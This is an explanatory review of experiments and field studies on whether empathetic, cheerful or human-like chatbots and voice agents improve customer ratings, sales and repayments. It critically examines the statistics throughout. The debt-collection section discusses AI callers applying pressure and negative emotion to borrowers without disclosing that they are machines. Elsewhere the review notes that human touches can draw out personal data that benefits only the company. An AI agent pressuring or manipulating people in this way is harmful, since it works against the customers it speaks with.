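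Two coders scored each task from 1 to 9 for how far it required understanding emotions and responding to social cues. If a lack of empathy held chatbots back, they should have fallen further behind on tasks with high scores, but the scores had no significant effect. Although this is the finding most relevant to empathy, it is only weak evidence that empathy doesn't matter. The average task across all types of agent scored about 3, so the data include few very emotional conversations.

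These comparisons between studies are not randomised either. Researchers who name their chatbot, for example, may also write better dialogue for it. The true effects for chatbots varied widely even after allowing for all the features in the model. An individual comparison between a typical chatbot and a human could plausibly produce a correlation from about −0.5 to 0.3.

### Warmth and competence

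An apology mostly conveys warmth, while a quick and correct answer conveys competence. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of these two impressions. It updates the earlier dataset with studies up to November 2025 and fits a *path model*, a set of linked regressions, from perceptions of the agent, through appraisals of the agent and the company, to the customer's intentions. Much of the data also appears in Gelbrich's analysis, so the two analyses should not count as independent confirmation.

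Customers saw automated agents as less warm than humans (−0.251) and slightly less competent (−0.133). Perceived warmth and competence were associated with better appraisals of the agent to about the same degree (0.194 and 0.227). Only perceived competence was directly linked to better appraisals of the company (0.255) and to stronger intentions (0.167).

Multiplying the coefficients along each route through the model and adding the products gives the total link with intentions. Counting only significant paths, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived competence goes with intentions that are about 0.37 standard deviations stronger, compared with about 0.09 for warmth. A sympathetic sentence that makes an agent seem kinder but no more capable would therefore do little to make customers want to come back.

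That interpretation holds only if the perceptions cause the intentions, which a path model built on correlations can't establish. A customer whose problem is solved may rate the agent as competent and also plan to return, whatever she thought of its manner. Perceived warmth and competence are also strongly correlated (r = 0.63), which makes it hard to separate their contributions.

The model also suggests that an agent may not have to seem human before it can seem warm. A version in which customers judge humanlikeness, warmth and competence in parallel fitted the data well, but a version in which they judge humanlikeness first did not. This result is provisional because the correlation between humanlikeness and intentions came from a single study of 205 people. If the result holds up, companies could make an agent seem warmer without adding humanlike features such as a face.

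Miederer and colleagues found that the situation also affects these perceptions. In tasks that could hurt a customer's self-esteem, automated agents no longer seemed less competent than humans, and the gap in warmth narrowed from −0.266 to −0.189. In tasks where bystanders could see the customer struggle, the gap in warmth widened from −0.199 to −0.375. A private chat about an unpaid bill falls under the more favourable condition in both comparisons, because it could hurt the customer's self-esteem and there are no bystanders.

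### Do opinions move more than actions?

Qin and colleagues found that empathy had an effect of 0.45 on users' evaluations of an agent and 0.11 on their use of it. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but that does not prove the two differ, so they have to be compared directly. If the estimates are independent, the difference of 0.34 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.60. Empathy therefore probably affects evaluations more than use, though the difference could be small.

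A shortage of studies can't fully explain the smaller effect on use. The degrees of freedom in Qin's checks for publication bias imply that 11 studies measured use and 11 measured psychological outcomes. The confidence interval for use is narrower than the one for psychological outcomes, and its upper limit of 0.26 is well below the average effects for the other two outcomes. A shortage of data is a much better explanation for the uncertain results on health and on purchases from chatbots.

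Single experiments often find no effect because their *power*, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, is low. The average study in Qin's analysis had about 180 participants. With two equal groups, that gives a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.45, but only about an 11% chance of detecting one of 0.11. Detecting the smaller effect four times in five would take about 1,300 people per group.

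Noisy measurement could also shrink the standardised effect on use by increasing the spread of scores. But if the true effects were equal and evaluations were measured without error, random error would have to make up about 94% of the variation in use scores to reduce the effect from 0.45 to 0.11.

Behaviour also varies for reasons other than error. Whether someone buys depends on price, need and how much money she has, so even a valuable change in an agent will look small on a standardised scale. Raising the share of customers who buy from 5% to 6% is an effect of about 0.11 by the usual conversion for yes-or-no outcomes. That looks negligible beside 0.45, but the company would sell to 20% more customers. An experiment would need around 8,000 customers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, far more than a typical laboratory study has.

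In Qin's analysis, "use" combines what users disclosed to the agent with whether they said they intended to use it, so it is not purely a measure of behaviour.

Gelbrich's results for chatbots also show a drop between outcomes concerning the agent and those concerning the company, rather than between opinions and behaviour. The difference from humans was −0.237 for appraisals of the agent, but −0.060 for appraisals of the company, such as satisfaction, and −0.059 for behaviour towards it, such as purchases. These figures suggest that the effect weakens as the outcome gets further from the agent. The parcel study showed a similar decline, from perceived empathy to satisfaction to the intention to recommend.

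Actions can also change a great deal when they are aimed at the agent. Zhou and colleagues found that people behaved much less generously towards agents than towards humans (g = −0.648), for example by sharing less money with them in economic games. This difference was one of the largest in the analysis and larger than the gap in likeability. The partner's identity mattered in these games because the partner stood to gain, whereas the agent is a minor part of a customer's decision about whether to reorder from a shop.

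An outcome's distance from the agent therefore explains the pooled results better than whether the outcome is a rating or a behaviour. This explanation is tentative because Gelbrich and Zhou compared agents with humans and did not test empathetic wording, and only seven of the chatbot effects concern what customers did with their money.

### Old bots and imagined conversations

Most of this evidence comes from agents that companies would no longer install. Gelbrich's search ended in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT was released. Qin's ended at the end of 2023 and Zhou's in February 2024. Because studies take time to run and publish, most of those included must have used scripted or rule-based bots, or people pretending to be bots. Miederer's search ran until November 2025, but it includes only slightly more studies than Gelbrich's (354 compared with 327).

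Language models could strengthen or weaken the effects of empathy. An agent that responds to a customer's actual complaint may seem more sincere than one that gives a stock apology. But the "neutral" version of a modern agent is already polite and fluent, which leaves less for added empathy to improve.

The effects in Qin's data may have shrunk over time. The effect on use fell by 0.04 for each later year of publication, possibly because the novelty was wearing off. The effect on psychological outcomes fell by 0.26 a year, but those studies all appeared after 2019. At that rate, the effect would have fallen by about 0.8 from 2020 to 2023, which is more than the average effect, so a few unusually strong early results seem a likelier cause than a steady trend. Gelbrich and colleagues found that more recent chatbots compared better with humans, which is compatible with a shrinking benefit from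 added social skills if the chatbots' basic performance was improving.

The other weakness is that many of the experiments relied on scenarios. About 70% of the studies in Gelbrich's analysis were scenario experiments, and only about 20% were field experiments. In 18 of Qin's 25 studies, participants talked to a working agent, which is more realistic than a scenario, but only three of the 25 took place in the field.

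Whether people imagine a conversation or actually have one seems to affect how they rate an agent. In Zhou's analysis, people who imagined dealing with an agent rated it well below a human on qualities such as rapport, empathy and concern for the customer. Among people who had a live conversation, the difference was not significant. Scenario studies may therefore measure people's expectations of a machine more than how it treats them. An empathetic sentence could seem more valuable in a scenario, where it contradicts those expectations, than in a real chat.

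## How an empathetic message changes a customer's judgement

When an agent tells a customer "I'm sorry, that must be frustrating", she may like the agent more and calm down a little. At the same time, she may wonder whether a machine can understand frustration, or suspect that it is apologising because it can't help. Some of these reactions raise her rating of the agent and others lower it, so experiments on similar messages can reach opposite results.

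Researchers have mostly tested five routes from the message to the rating:

- Emotional contagion, in which people catch the mood of whoever they are dealing with, usually without noticing.
- Warmth, which the message can raise.
- Competence, which it can raise or lower.
- Violated expectations, when the agent behaves in a way the customer didn't expect from a machine, or falls short of a standard that its own manner led her to expect.
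- Reactance, if she finds the sympathy intrusive.

The usual test of a route is a *mediation analysis*. Researchers randomly assign the wording, then measure both the suspected route (say, warmth) and satisfaction. They split the total effect of the wording into two parts:

total effect = (effect of wording on warmth × link between warmth and satisfaction) + direct effect

The product in brackets is the *indirect effect*, and the direct effect is the part of the message's effect that warmth doesn't explain. The wording was randomly assigned, so its effect on warmth is causal. The link between warmth and satisfaction is only a correlation, because how warm the agent seemed was not randomly assigned. The evidence that a message changed ratings is therefore usually stronger than the evidence about why it did.

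### Cheerful chatbots and businesslike customers

Han, Yin and Zhang's *Bots with Feelings* (2022) tests contagion and violated expectations in three laboratory experiments. The researchers varied cheerfulness rather than empathy. The cheerful agents used words such as "delighted" and "excited" and more exclamation points, according to Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022).

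In the first experiment, 155 students asked for help with an item missing from an order. The agent introduced itself as either a human or a bot, and its tone was either neutral ("I am handling your request today") or cheerful ("I am delighted to handle your request today!"). Cheerfulness raised satisfaction with the human agent from 5.86 to 6.57 on a seven-point scale (Mitchell, 2023, *Wall Street Journal*), but it made no significant difference for the bot.

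With about 39 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit of cheerfulness in the bot. It had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the size Rohden and Espartel found for restaurant and hotel bookings. The researchers conclude only that cheerfulness helps a human agent more than it helps a bot.

In the second experiment, 88 participants imagined returning a textbook and chatted with a cheerful or a neutral bot. They then answered questions about the relationship they expect with a service agent. *Communal* customers expect a personal relationship, while *exchange* customers want to complete a transaction.

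| Average rating (1 to 7) | Neutral bot | Cheerful bot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, communal customers | 5.46 | 6.35 | +0.89 |
| Satisfaction, exchange customers | 6.71 | 6.28 | −0.43 |
| Service quality, communal customers | 5.22 | 6.11 | +0.89 |
| Service quality, exchange customers | 6.43 | 5.86 | −0.57 |

Zhang told Mitchell that exchange-oriented students really don't like chatbots to have emotions, but the exchange-oriented and communal groups were almost equally satisfied with the cheerful bot (the two averages were 6.35 and 6.28). Communal customers rated the neutral bot 1.25 points lower than exchange-oriented customers did. On these averages, a cheerful bot would produce higher overall satisfaction than a neutral one in any shop where more than a third of the customers were communal.

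The 0.43-point drop among exchange customers could also be due to chance. If scores had a spread of about one point and the four groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the change would be about −1.0 to 0.2. The 1.32-point difference between the two groups' reactions is less likely to be due to chance, because its interval under the same assumptions is roughly 0.5 to 2.2.

Another problem is that participants described their orientation after the chat, so a cheerful bot may have led some of them to describe themselves as more communal. Because researchers can't randomly assign an orientation, communal customers may also differ from exchange customers in other ways, such as how often they use chatbots.

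The third experiment, with 177 undergraduates, looked at why the bot's cheerfulness had so little effect. In Delve's *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don’t Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service*, Han explains that people caught the bot's good mood, much as they would a human's, but the cheerfulness also clashed with their belief that machines can't feel, and the two effects cancelled out. An average effect of zero can therefore come from two real effects, and a company might do better by reducing the clash than by dropping the friendly tone.

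McGill University's *Bots with feelings* dates these experiments to 2019 and 2020, before most people had talked to a fluent language model. If surprise caused the harm, it should have faded since, but it would last longer if people object in principle to a machine that says it is delighted.

### Warmth and competence in routine bookings

Rohden and Espartel measured warmth and competence in their restaurant scenario, which had 185 participants, and their hotel scenario, which had 286. The restaurant chatbot confirmed a table, and the empathetic version said before confirming, "I believe this will be the ideal atmosphere for a celebration." The hotel chatbot did much the same for a couple's wedding anniversary.

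On five-point scales, the added sentence raised perceived warmth by 1.29 points for the restaurant and 0.76 for the hotel, but perceived competence by only 0.28 and 0.21. In the hotel data, each extra point of warmth was associated with 0.59 points more satisfaction, and each extra point of competence with 0.82. Competence therefore had the stronger association with satisfaction, as in Miederer's pooled analysis, but the added sentence changed warmth far more.

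Multiplying these figures for the hotel gives an indirect effect of about 0.45 through warmth and 0.17 through competence. Together they come to 0.62, about twice the total effect of 0.30. The sum can exceed the total because the researchers tested the two routes in separate models, and warmth and competence overlap, as in Miederer's data. The data can't show which impression produced the effect.

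The restaurant figures are odder. The route through warmth accounts for an increase of 1.29 × 0.59, or about 0.76, but satisfaction rose by only 0.30, which leaves a statistically significant direct effect of −0.46. (The paper gives the indirect effect as 0.89, which doesn't fit its other figures.) Taken literally, this means people who found the two versions equally warm were less satisfied with the empathetic one. We would expect this if the empathetic sentence both charmed readers and put them off, as cheerfulness seems to have done in Han and her colleagues' experiments.

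The negative remainder could also have arisen if readers who were satisfied for other reasons rated the chatbot as warmer, which would inflate the link between warmth and satisfaction. This could well have happened, because the questionnaire seems to have asked about satisfaction first. In the hotel scenario, the remainder was only −0.15 and not significant.

The empathetic message also acknowledged the anniversary the hotel customer had mentioned. The neutral message confirmed the suite without referring to it. A message such as "Your anniversary booking is confirmed" might have raised perceived competence just as much without expressing emotion, but the experiment didn't include one.

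In experiments reported in *The Physical, Emotional, and Autonomous Anthropomorphism of Service Chatbots*, Hu, Acikgoz and Yu found that emotional cues made a chatbot seem warmer but did not make customers more satisfied. They had used a language model to analyse how consumers describe human-like chatbots, and identified three kinds of human-likeness: looking human, seeming to have emotions, and seeming to act on one's own initiative. Signs of initiative raised satisfaction by making the chatbot seem competent, while a human look had no significant effect.

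The researchers then combined the cues. Initiative raised satisfaction less when the chatbot was also emotional, because customers then took initiative as weaker evidence of competence. They found the same interaction in a further experiment. In the parcel example, an agent would get less credit for redirecting the parcel unprompted if it also said how sad the delay made it feel. This is better evidence than a single measured route, because the researchers looked at both kinds of cue and found the interaction twice.

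Hu and colleagues think emotional cues fail mainly in practical services such as banking and online shopping. But Rohden and Espartel class parcel tracking as practical and restaurant booking as more emotional, and the effect on satisfaction was larger for parcel tracking. Chance could explain the difference, but there is no sign of a smaller effect in the practical task. One possible reason is that the parcel chatbot only asked for a number, so it showed little initiative that sympathy could obscure.

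### Sympathy that provokes irritation

Complaints give an agent more reason to be sympathetic than most routine contacts do, but the results for complaints are less favorable. *Bots with Empathy* (Han, Yin and Zhang, *MIS Quarterly*, 2026) reports three experiments on chatbots that acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative feelings, one of them with a live language model.

University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* gives "I share your frustration" as an example of what a human employee might say to calm a customer. When a chatbot used the same tactic, customers often felt reactance, disliking the idea that a machine could recognise and respond to their emotions. They then saw the chatbot as less competent and gave lower ratings for service quality and satisfaction. Empathy from a human agent still worked, according to University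 of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026).

One experiment used a live model, so clumsy scripts can't fully explain why people mind machines that express emotion. The result is also evidence against the idea that people will stop minding once the machines are fluent.

"I share your frustration" implies that the agent has noticed a feeling and that it has the feeling too. An agent can avoid both claims by commenting on the delay instead: "Waiting three extra days for a birthday present is frustrating." If the claim to share a feeling causes most of the reactance, this milder sentence should avoid most of it. If people mainly dislike a machine detecting their feelings, the milder sentence should help less, because the agent has still responded to the customer's mood. A simple experiment could compare the two sentences, but until someone runs it, advice to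 use the milder one is a guess.

In the earlier *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service*, the same three researchers (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022) proposed that the effect depends on whether the sympathy is about a bad experience with a purchase or a failure by the chatbot itself. They expected sympathy about the purchase to make the chatbot seem warmer and improve ratings, and sympathy about the chatbot's own failure to make it seem less competent and lower ratings. Their laboratory experiments gave what they call suggestive evidence for both predictions.

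The distinction makes sense for the parcel customer. An agent that sympathises about the late present is taking her side, but one that says "It must be frustrating that I keep misunderstanding you" is reminding her of its own mistakes. In *Bots with Empathy*, however, customers reacted badly to having their feelings recognised at all, so even sympathy about the delay looks less safe than it did in the earlier paper. The later paper deserves more weight because it includes a live model and its evidence is more than suggestive.

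### Angry customers and chatbots that look capable

In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) studied a different kind of violated expectation, using a large set of customer chats from an international telecommunications company and four experiments. When customers arrived angry, a more human-like chatbot left them less satisfied, lowered their opinion of the company and made them less willing to buy from it again. Customers who weren't angry did not react this way.

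*Blame the Bot* proposes that a human-like chatbot leads people to expect more ability than it has, and that angry customers react badly when it falls short. The study varied features such as names and avatars, so it does not show that sympathetic words have the same effect, although reviews of empathetic AI often cite it as if it did.

Which expectation the agent violates also matters. In *Bots with Feelings*, customers expected a machine to have no emotions, so a cheerful one could bother them even when it did its job. A company with this problem should tone down the emotion. In *Blame the Bot*, customers expected a human-like chatbot to be good at its job, so the harm should shrink if it performs well. In that case, a company could keep the tone and either improve the agent or promise less.

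Perceived competence also matters in *Understanding consumer reactions to chatbot service failures*, which reports a Wizard of Oz experiment (a hidden person plays the part of the software). After a service failure, dealing with a human agent softened participants' negative evaluations, while dealing with a chatbot made them worse. The researchers attribute the difference to the human's higher perceived competence. They compared types of agent and did not vary empathy, so the result helps explain only why a failing chatbot starts at a disadvantage.

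### Asking for sympathy or offering a solution

Haupt, Rozumowski and colleagues (2023), in *Seeking empathy or suggesting a solution?*, studied what a chatbot should write after it fails to understand a request. They first looked at the failure messages of 101 chatbots in business, education and public administration. Most of the messages that weren't plain error messages either sought the user's empathy or suggested a way forward.

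An empathy-seeking message asks customers to be understanding towards the chatbot, for example "I'm still learning, so please bear with me", rather than expressing empathy for them. The experiments therefore can't show whether sympathy for the customer works, but they do compare an emotional appeal with a practical one.

In three experiments, appealing for empathy and suggesting a solution after a chatbot failed both improved satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. The appeal worked more through warmth, and the solution more through competence. According to the review of earlier work by Carrilho, Wagner and colleagues, in *The feeling skills gap*, the appeal worked better when the chatbot seemed responsible and after two failures in a row, while the solution worked better when the user seemed responsible.

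This is plausible. A customer who has typed the wrong order number needs to know what to type, and a plea for patience would waste her time. After a chatbot has failed twice, customers may not trust another suggestion.

Appeals for sympathy may have a drawback that satisfaction scores don't measure. Haupt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a chatbot responded to a service failure as a helper, a victim or a "persecutor". Users were about equally frustrated by all three, and were more satisfied with the helper and the victim than with the persecutor. But they harassed the victim significantly more than the helper.

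### A voice agent that kept misunderstanding

The best result for empathy after a failure comes from *No Hard Feelings*, a live voice experiment by Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues in which 394 people called a simulated bank about a missing $500 transfer. Half spoke to an agent that detected emotion in their voices, responded with supportive language and adjusted its tone. The other half spoke to an agent that was polite and professional but did not acknowledge feelings. In half of the calls, the researchers also instructed the agent to misunderstand the caller repeatedly before resolving the issue.

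When the call went smoothly, the two agents did about equally well. When the agent kept misunderstanding, average satisfaction was 4.34 with the empathetic agent and 3.36 with the other. Callers also scored lower for verbal aggression with the empathetic agent (3.79 against 4.22). Although the money was imaginary, callers experienced real misunderstandings, which makes their frustration more believable than in a scenario that tells readers they are annoyed.

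This could help explain why average effects are often small. Suppose an empathetic agent raises satisfaction by 0.98 points in calls with repeated misunderstandings and has no effect in other calls. If one call in ten has repeated misunderstandings, average satisfaction rises by only about 0.1 points. A company would hardly notice this in its monthly score, even though the callers who needed the sympathy would benefit a good deal.

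The researchers attributed the benefit to *mind perception*, how far the agent seems able to think and feel, which in turn affected *social presence*, the sense of being with someone. The indirect effect on satisfaction through both was 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.34). They call this full mediation because the remaining direct effect was not significant. But 0.21 is a small part of the 0.98-point difference in the difficult calls, so other mechanisms probably mattered too.

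Han and her colleagues found almost the reverse. In their experiments, signs of feeling in a machine clashed with what people expected and lowered ratings, whereas in the bank experiment, an agent that seemed to have more of a mind got higher ratings. Both teams measured these perceptions without randomly assigning them, so neither explanation is secure. The callers had also just been misunderstood several times, and may have felt that some recognition of their irritation was overdue.

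Efthymiou and colleagues also scored what callers said during the calls, using a list that rates individual words as positive or negative. The average score was 0.20 with the empathetic agent and −0.16 with the other. This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on what callers remembered afterwards. Some of the difference may come from politeness, though, since people tend to thank an agent that has just comforted them.

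In the difficult calls, anger in callers' voices rose by 0.00077 per message with the non-empathetic agent and showed no significant change with the empathetic one (−0.00019). The difference between these two slopes is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a slope fitted across the messages measures a gradual rise, not the spike in anger at the moment of failure that the researchers say empathy prevented. The rise was also small, about 0.015 over 20 messages.

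Hume AI sells this voice technology and employs one of the researchers, and its software both produced the empathy and measured the anger. The satisfaction scores came from the callers, so they don't rely on the software to measure its own effect. An independent replication would still be useful, particularly with another company's agent.

Carrilho and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about voice agents. In their first study, 130 Portuguese participants, 95% of them women, read about a customer's phone call to report a scratched household appliance. The agent was either a person or an AI, and in both versions it apologised, explained what had happened, sent a replacement within two hours and offered a gift card. On seven-point scales, participants rated the AI 1.63 points lower than the human for empathy. They also rated the company lower for how well it puts customers first,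 at 5.09 with the AI and 5.68 with the human.

Participants in this study did not hear a voice, so it shows that people expect less care from an AI but provides little evidence of how they would respond to a good synthetic voice. A later study by the same team suggests that the AI's disadvantage is limited to tasks that call for feeling. When the recovery called for technical or analytical skill, customers judged the company about the same whether the agent was a human or an AI.

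### What could reconcile the results

Carrilho and colleagues list 14 earlier studies of service recovery by AI and classify customers' responses as positive in four, mixed in nine and negative in one. Some of these studies concern cuteness or the gender of the voice, but the results for empathy are also mixed. The outcome depends on the conditions, and researchers have tested some of the conditions that might matter much better than others.

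Perceived competence explains more of the results than anything else:

| What the chatbot did | Perceived competence | Satisfaction or service rating |
|---|---|---|
| Added a friendly remark to a routine booking | Rose slightly | Rose |
| Showed emotion in a practical service | Gained less from signs of initiative | No gain, and a smaller benefit from initiative |
| Sympathised about a bad purchase | No change | Rose |
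| Sympathised about its own failure | Fell | Fell |
| Mirrored the customer's frustration | Fell | Fell |

Ratings fell only where the message made the chatbot seem less capable. This fits *Blame the Bot* and the Wizard of Oz experiment, since customers in both seem to have reacted badly to a lack of ability. It would also explain why the same sentence can help in a booking and hurt in a complaint. A friendly remark is a bonus after the chatbot has confirmed a table, but sympathy may look like a substitute for help when the chatbot has achieved nothing.

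The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational, and an unhappy customer may rate an agent poorly on every question, including competence. Hu and colleagues come closest to a proper test because they studied signs of initiative and emotion in combination. A more direct test would have some agents find the parcel at once and others struggle to find it, with half of each group also expressing sympathy.

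Studies that tested blame as an explanation have had conflicting results, so a company can't decide when to express empathy based on fault alone. When the agent itself was at fault, sympathy seems to have hurt the chatbots in *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* and helped the voice agent at the simulated bank. Haupt and colleagues also found that an emotional message did better when the chatbot was to blame, but their message asked for sympathy instead of offering it.

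Another possible explanation is precision. Septianto's service robot did better when it named customers' anger than when it used a vaguer word, though the comparison didn't include a robot that kept quiet. This result is hard to reconcile with the reactance explanation, because if people mainly resent a machine that reads their emotions, the more accurate reading should have bothered them more. The bank's voice agent detected emotion from callers' speech, which is arguably more intrusive, yet callers were more satisfied with it after failures. Reactance probably depends on something more specific than recognition, such as a claim to share the feeling or sympathy offered before any help, but nobody has isolated it.

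The medium may matter as well. Carrilho and colleagues cite an experiment in which empathetic replies after a failure built more trust when the agent used both text and voice than when it used text alone. Customers also felt closer to the agent and more willing to keep using it. A voice can convey concern through pace and tone without saying "I understand how you feel", which might avoid some of the reactance, though this is only a proposal. The bank experiment had no text version, and its empathetic agent changed both its words and its tone, so we can't tell which of them helped.

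There is some direct evidence that urgency matters. In one experiment that Carrilho and colleagues summarise, apologies and similar gestures from an AI agent made customers more forgiving when they had time to spare and less forgiving when they were in a hurry. In another, customers were more tolerant of a cute assistant's mistakes only when they weren't pressed for time. Customers in a hurry have a practical reason to resent a message that doesn't help them with their problem.

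Compensation seems to matter too. In one set of experiments in the same review, customers were less satisfied with AI agents than with human ones when the agents offered only gestures such as an apology, but equally satisfied with both when the agents offered money. How an agent apologizes probably matters less once the customer has a refund.

Whether the problem gets solved is the most important candidate, and among the least tested. The bank's agent always eventually found the missing transfer, the restaurant and hotel bookings all went through, and Mario sent a replacement within two hours whether he was a person or an AI. Holding the outcome constant isolates the effect of the agent's manner, but it means these experiments don't show how sympathy affects a customer whose problem isn't solved. It might soften her disappointment, or it might seem like a polite refusal.

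## What field experiments show about purchases, repayments and habits

Most of the ratings described so far came from people with nothing at stake. Field experiments record what real users do with their own money, time or data, so they are a better test of whether an agent's manner affects behavior.

Few field experiments vary empathy alone. Some change the agent's general tone, others add human touches such as jokes, and the largest reported effects come from comparing AI agents with human staff. The outcomes they record also don't always benefit the user. For example, a new subscription helps the company even if the customer doesn't get her money's worth.

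### Subscriptions and sales

The travel site Tern has an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that answers questions about destinations and rearranges users' itineraries. In *Persuasive or Neutral?*, Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues (2025) randomly gave it one of three sets of instructions between November 2024 and April 2025. The first asked for an enthusiastic tone, emojis where appropriate and the persona of "a charming hotel concierge". The second asked for a neutral, expressionless tone, and the third did not specify a tone. Nothing else differed, so this is an unusually clean test, but it tests enthusiasm rather than empathy.

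After two days, the site asked users to pay $5 to keep one itinerary or $29 for unlimited itineraries for a year. It also had affiliate links, which typically earn a site a commission.

| | Enthusiastic | Neutral | No tone instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who chatted | 86 | 105 | 91 |
| Subscribed | 13 (15.1%) | 15 (14.3%) | 5 (5.5%) |
| Clicked an affiliate link | 17 (19.8%) | 21 (20.0%) | 18 (19.8%) |

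Users wrote messages about 11 words longer to the enthusiastic assistant than to either of the other two (95% confidence interval for the difference from the neutral version, roughly 3 to 19). They didn't send it significantly more messages, and the median user in every group sent two. The researchers treat message length as a sign of engagement, but a longer message also takes more effort to write and isn't evidence that the user got a better trip.

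Enthusiastic and neutral agents sold about equally well. Their subscription rates differed by 0.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about −9 to 11, so enthusiasm could have helped or hurt sales substantially. The paper reports a *p-value* (the probability of a difference at least this big if there were no real effect) of 0.024, which would make the difference statistically significant. That must be a mistake, because the confidence interval beside it includes zero.

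Both versions with a tone instruction beat the one without by about nine points (roughly 1 to 18 in each case). Warmth can't be the reason, since the expressionless assistant did as well as the enthusiastic one. Perhaps any instruction about tone made the answers more consistent, but chance is at least as good an explanation. Only five people in the group without a tone instruction subscribed, and if one more had, neither difference would have been statistically significant.

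The assistant's enthusiasm also did not appear to spread to users' wording. People who chatted with the enthusiastic version used a smaller share of positive emotion words than people who chatted with the neutral one. Emotional contagion would have produced a larger share, but this is only one of 28 language features that the researchers compared.

An older experiment had a clearer effect on sales. In *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020) worked with a US retailer that buys used women's clothing from the public and resells it. They replaced its web form and emails with a chatbot on Facebook Messenger, which asked what the customer wanted to sell and made a cash offer. If she accepted, the chatbot took her name, address and phone number and produced a shipping label.

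In late 2018, a field experiment with 323 customers randomly and independently varied whether each customer's chatbot had three features: a human name with casual language and signs that it was reading and typing, a delay that imitated someone typing 70 words a minute, and a joke just before the offer. The study tests a human-like manner in general rather than empathy, and its chatbot predates today's language-model agents.

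With the plain chatbot, about 2.6% of customers completed a sale. The humanised versions did better:

| Human-like features | Increase in completed sales, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| One | 6.7 (−0.4 to 13.8) |
| Two | 5.0 (−1.7 to 11.7) |
| Three | 10.8 (0.0 to 21.6) |

Going from 2.6% to about 13% would be a fivefold increase, but only 27 customers completed a sale across all the versions. The paper's percentages imply that about 43 people encountered the plain chatbot and one of them sold anything, so a second seller would have doubled the baseline.

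Schanke and his co-authors therefore ran a second experiment the following summer, with 546 customers and only the first feature. The human name, casual language and typing signals raised completed sales by about 5 percentage points (p = 0.046, which implies an interval of roughly 0 to 10 points). A human-like manner probably helped this retailer, but neither experiment gives a precise estimate of how much.

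The researchers also randomly varied the cash offer around the usual $3.50 per item. Each extra dollar raised the share of completed sales by about 15 percentage points when the chatbot had all three features, but the size of the offer made no detectable difference with the plain chatbot. Schanke and colleagues suggest that people judge a human-like chatbot's offer for fairness, or start to negotiate, as they would with a person.

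By the model's estimates, an offer about 50 cents below the usual one would cancel the entire advantage of the humanised chatbot. The retailer couldn't use a friendly manner to buy clothes cheaply, because the same manner made customers focus more on the price. This result is tentative because there were so few sales, and the second experiment didn't test it.

The human touches may also have made customers more willing to share personal information. All three together raised the share who gave their legal name by 13.6 percentage points (roughly 2 to 25), but the share who chose a box size by only 6.6 (roughly −7 to 21). The two intervals overlap too much to show that the effect was larger for sensitive questions. Asking for this information was fair to customers, who needed to give a name and address to be paid for their clothes, but in another setting their willingness to share could benefit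 only the company.

*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five field experiments covering 123,946 calls in which a chatbot tried to persuade customers. Gentle and stern voices both did better than coquettish ones, and plain statements did better than questions. No voice was best for everyone, and the results varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call came at a weekend. If a stern voice can sell about as well as a gentle one, then warmth is one of several tones that can work.

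Human-like speech seems to help at an earlier stage, by getting people to respond. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomised a voice chatbot's calls to 11,000 truck drivers on the Chinese freight platform YunYou. Telling drivers that the caller was a chatbot lowered their response rate by about 11%, while making its speech more human-like raised it. A higher response rate helps the platform immediately, but drivers benefit only if the loads are worth carrying.

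### Repayments

The most striking figures on emotion come from debt collection, where *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports that AI agents outperformed human employees by 49% to 94%. The study compared the AI agents with employees doing the same job, not with an AI that showed less emotion. AI agents also differ from employees in voice, patience and consistency, so the figures don't measure how much worse an AI agent would perform if it stopped showing emotion.

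The researchers attribute the results to the AI agents displaying the emotions in their instructions, whether positive or negative, more faithfully than the employees did. This helped when the instructions suited the case, such as a negative manner for borrowers who were repeatedly late. When the instructions didn't suit the case, the AI collected less than the employees because it followed them anyway. Employees presumably softened or ignored instructions that weren't working.

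The AI's lead was also larger when the suitable emotion was negative. The study therefore supports matching the emotion to the borrower, which in some of the most profitable cases meant expressing displeasure. It is not evidence that empathy brings in money. The paper advises managers to use "negative-emotion AI strategically", which could mean heavy pressure on borrowers from a caller that never tires and doesn't disclose that it is an AI.

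Choi and colleagues found the reverse at a large Chinese online lender, where AI callers did worse than humans from the start. Each month, the company randomly selected a tenth of its newly late debts above 300 yuan (about $42). AI callers handled half of these until the fifth day, and humans handled the other half throughout.

By day five, AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than human callers. Humans then took over the AI's cases, and the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, then barely narrowed. In each of the next 12 months, borrowers first called by an AI were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to pay late.

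The lender left nearly all debts of 300 yuan or less with AI callers permanently, so the researchers could make a second comparison, between debts just under the limit and debts just over it. The AI's shortfall peaked at 9 percentage points after about a month and was still around 5 points after a year. Even after the researchers subtracted wages, the AI callers were less profitable than humans, except on smaller debts, where they were equally profitable.

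Recordings of the first calls that borrowers answered suggest why. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on an AI than on a human caller, but their conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter, and the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower. Those who promised the AI they would pay were also less likely to do so. Choi and his co-authors suggest that borrowers feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less embarrassed about breaking it.

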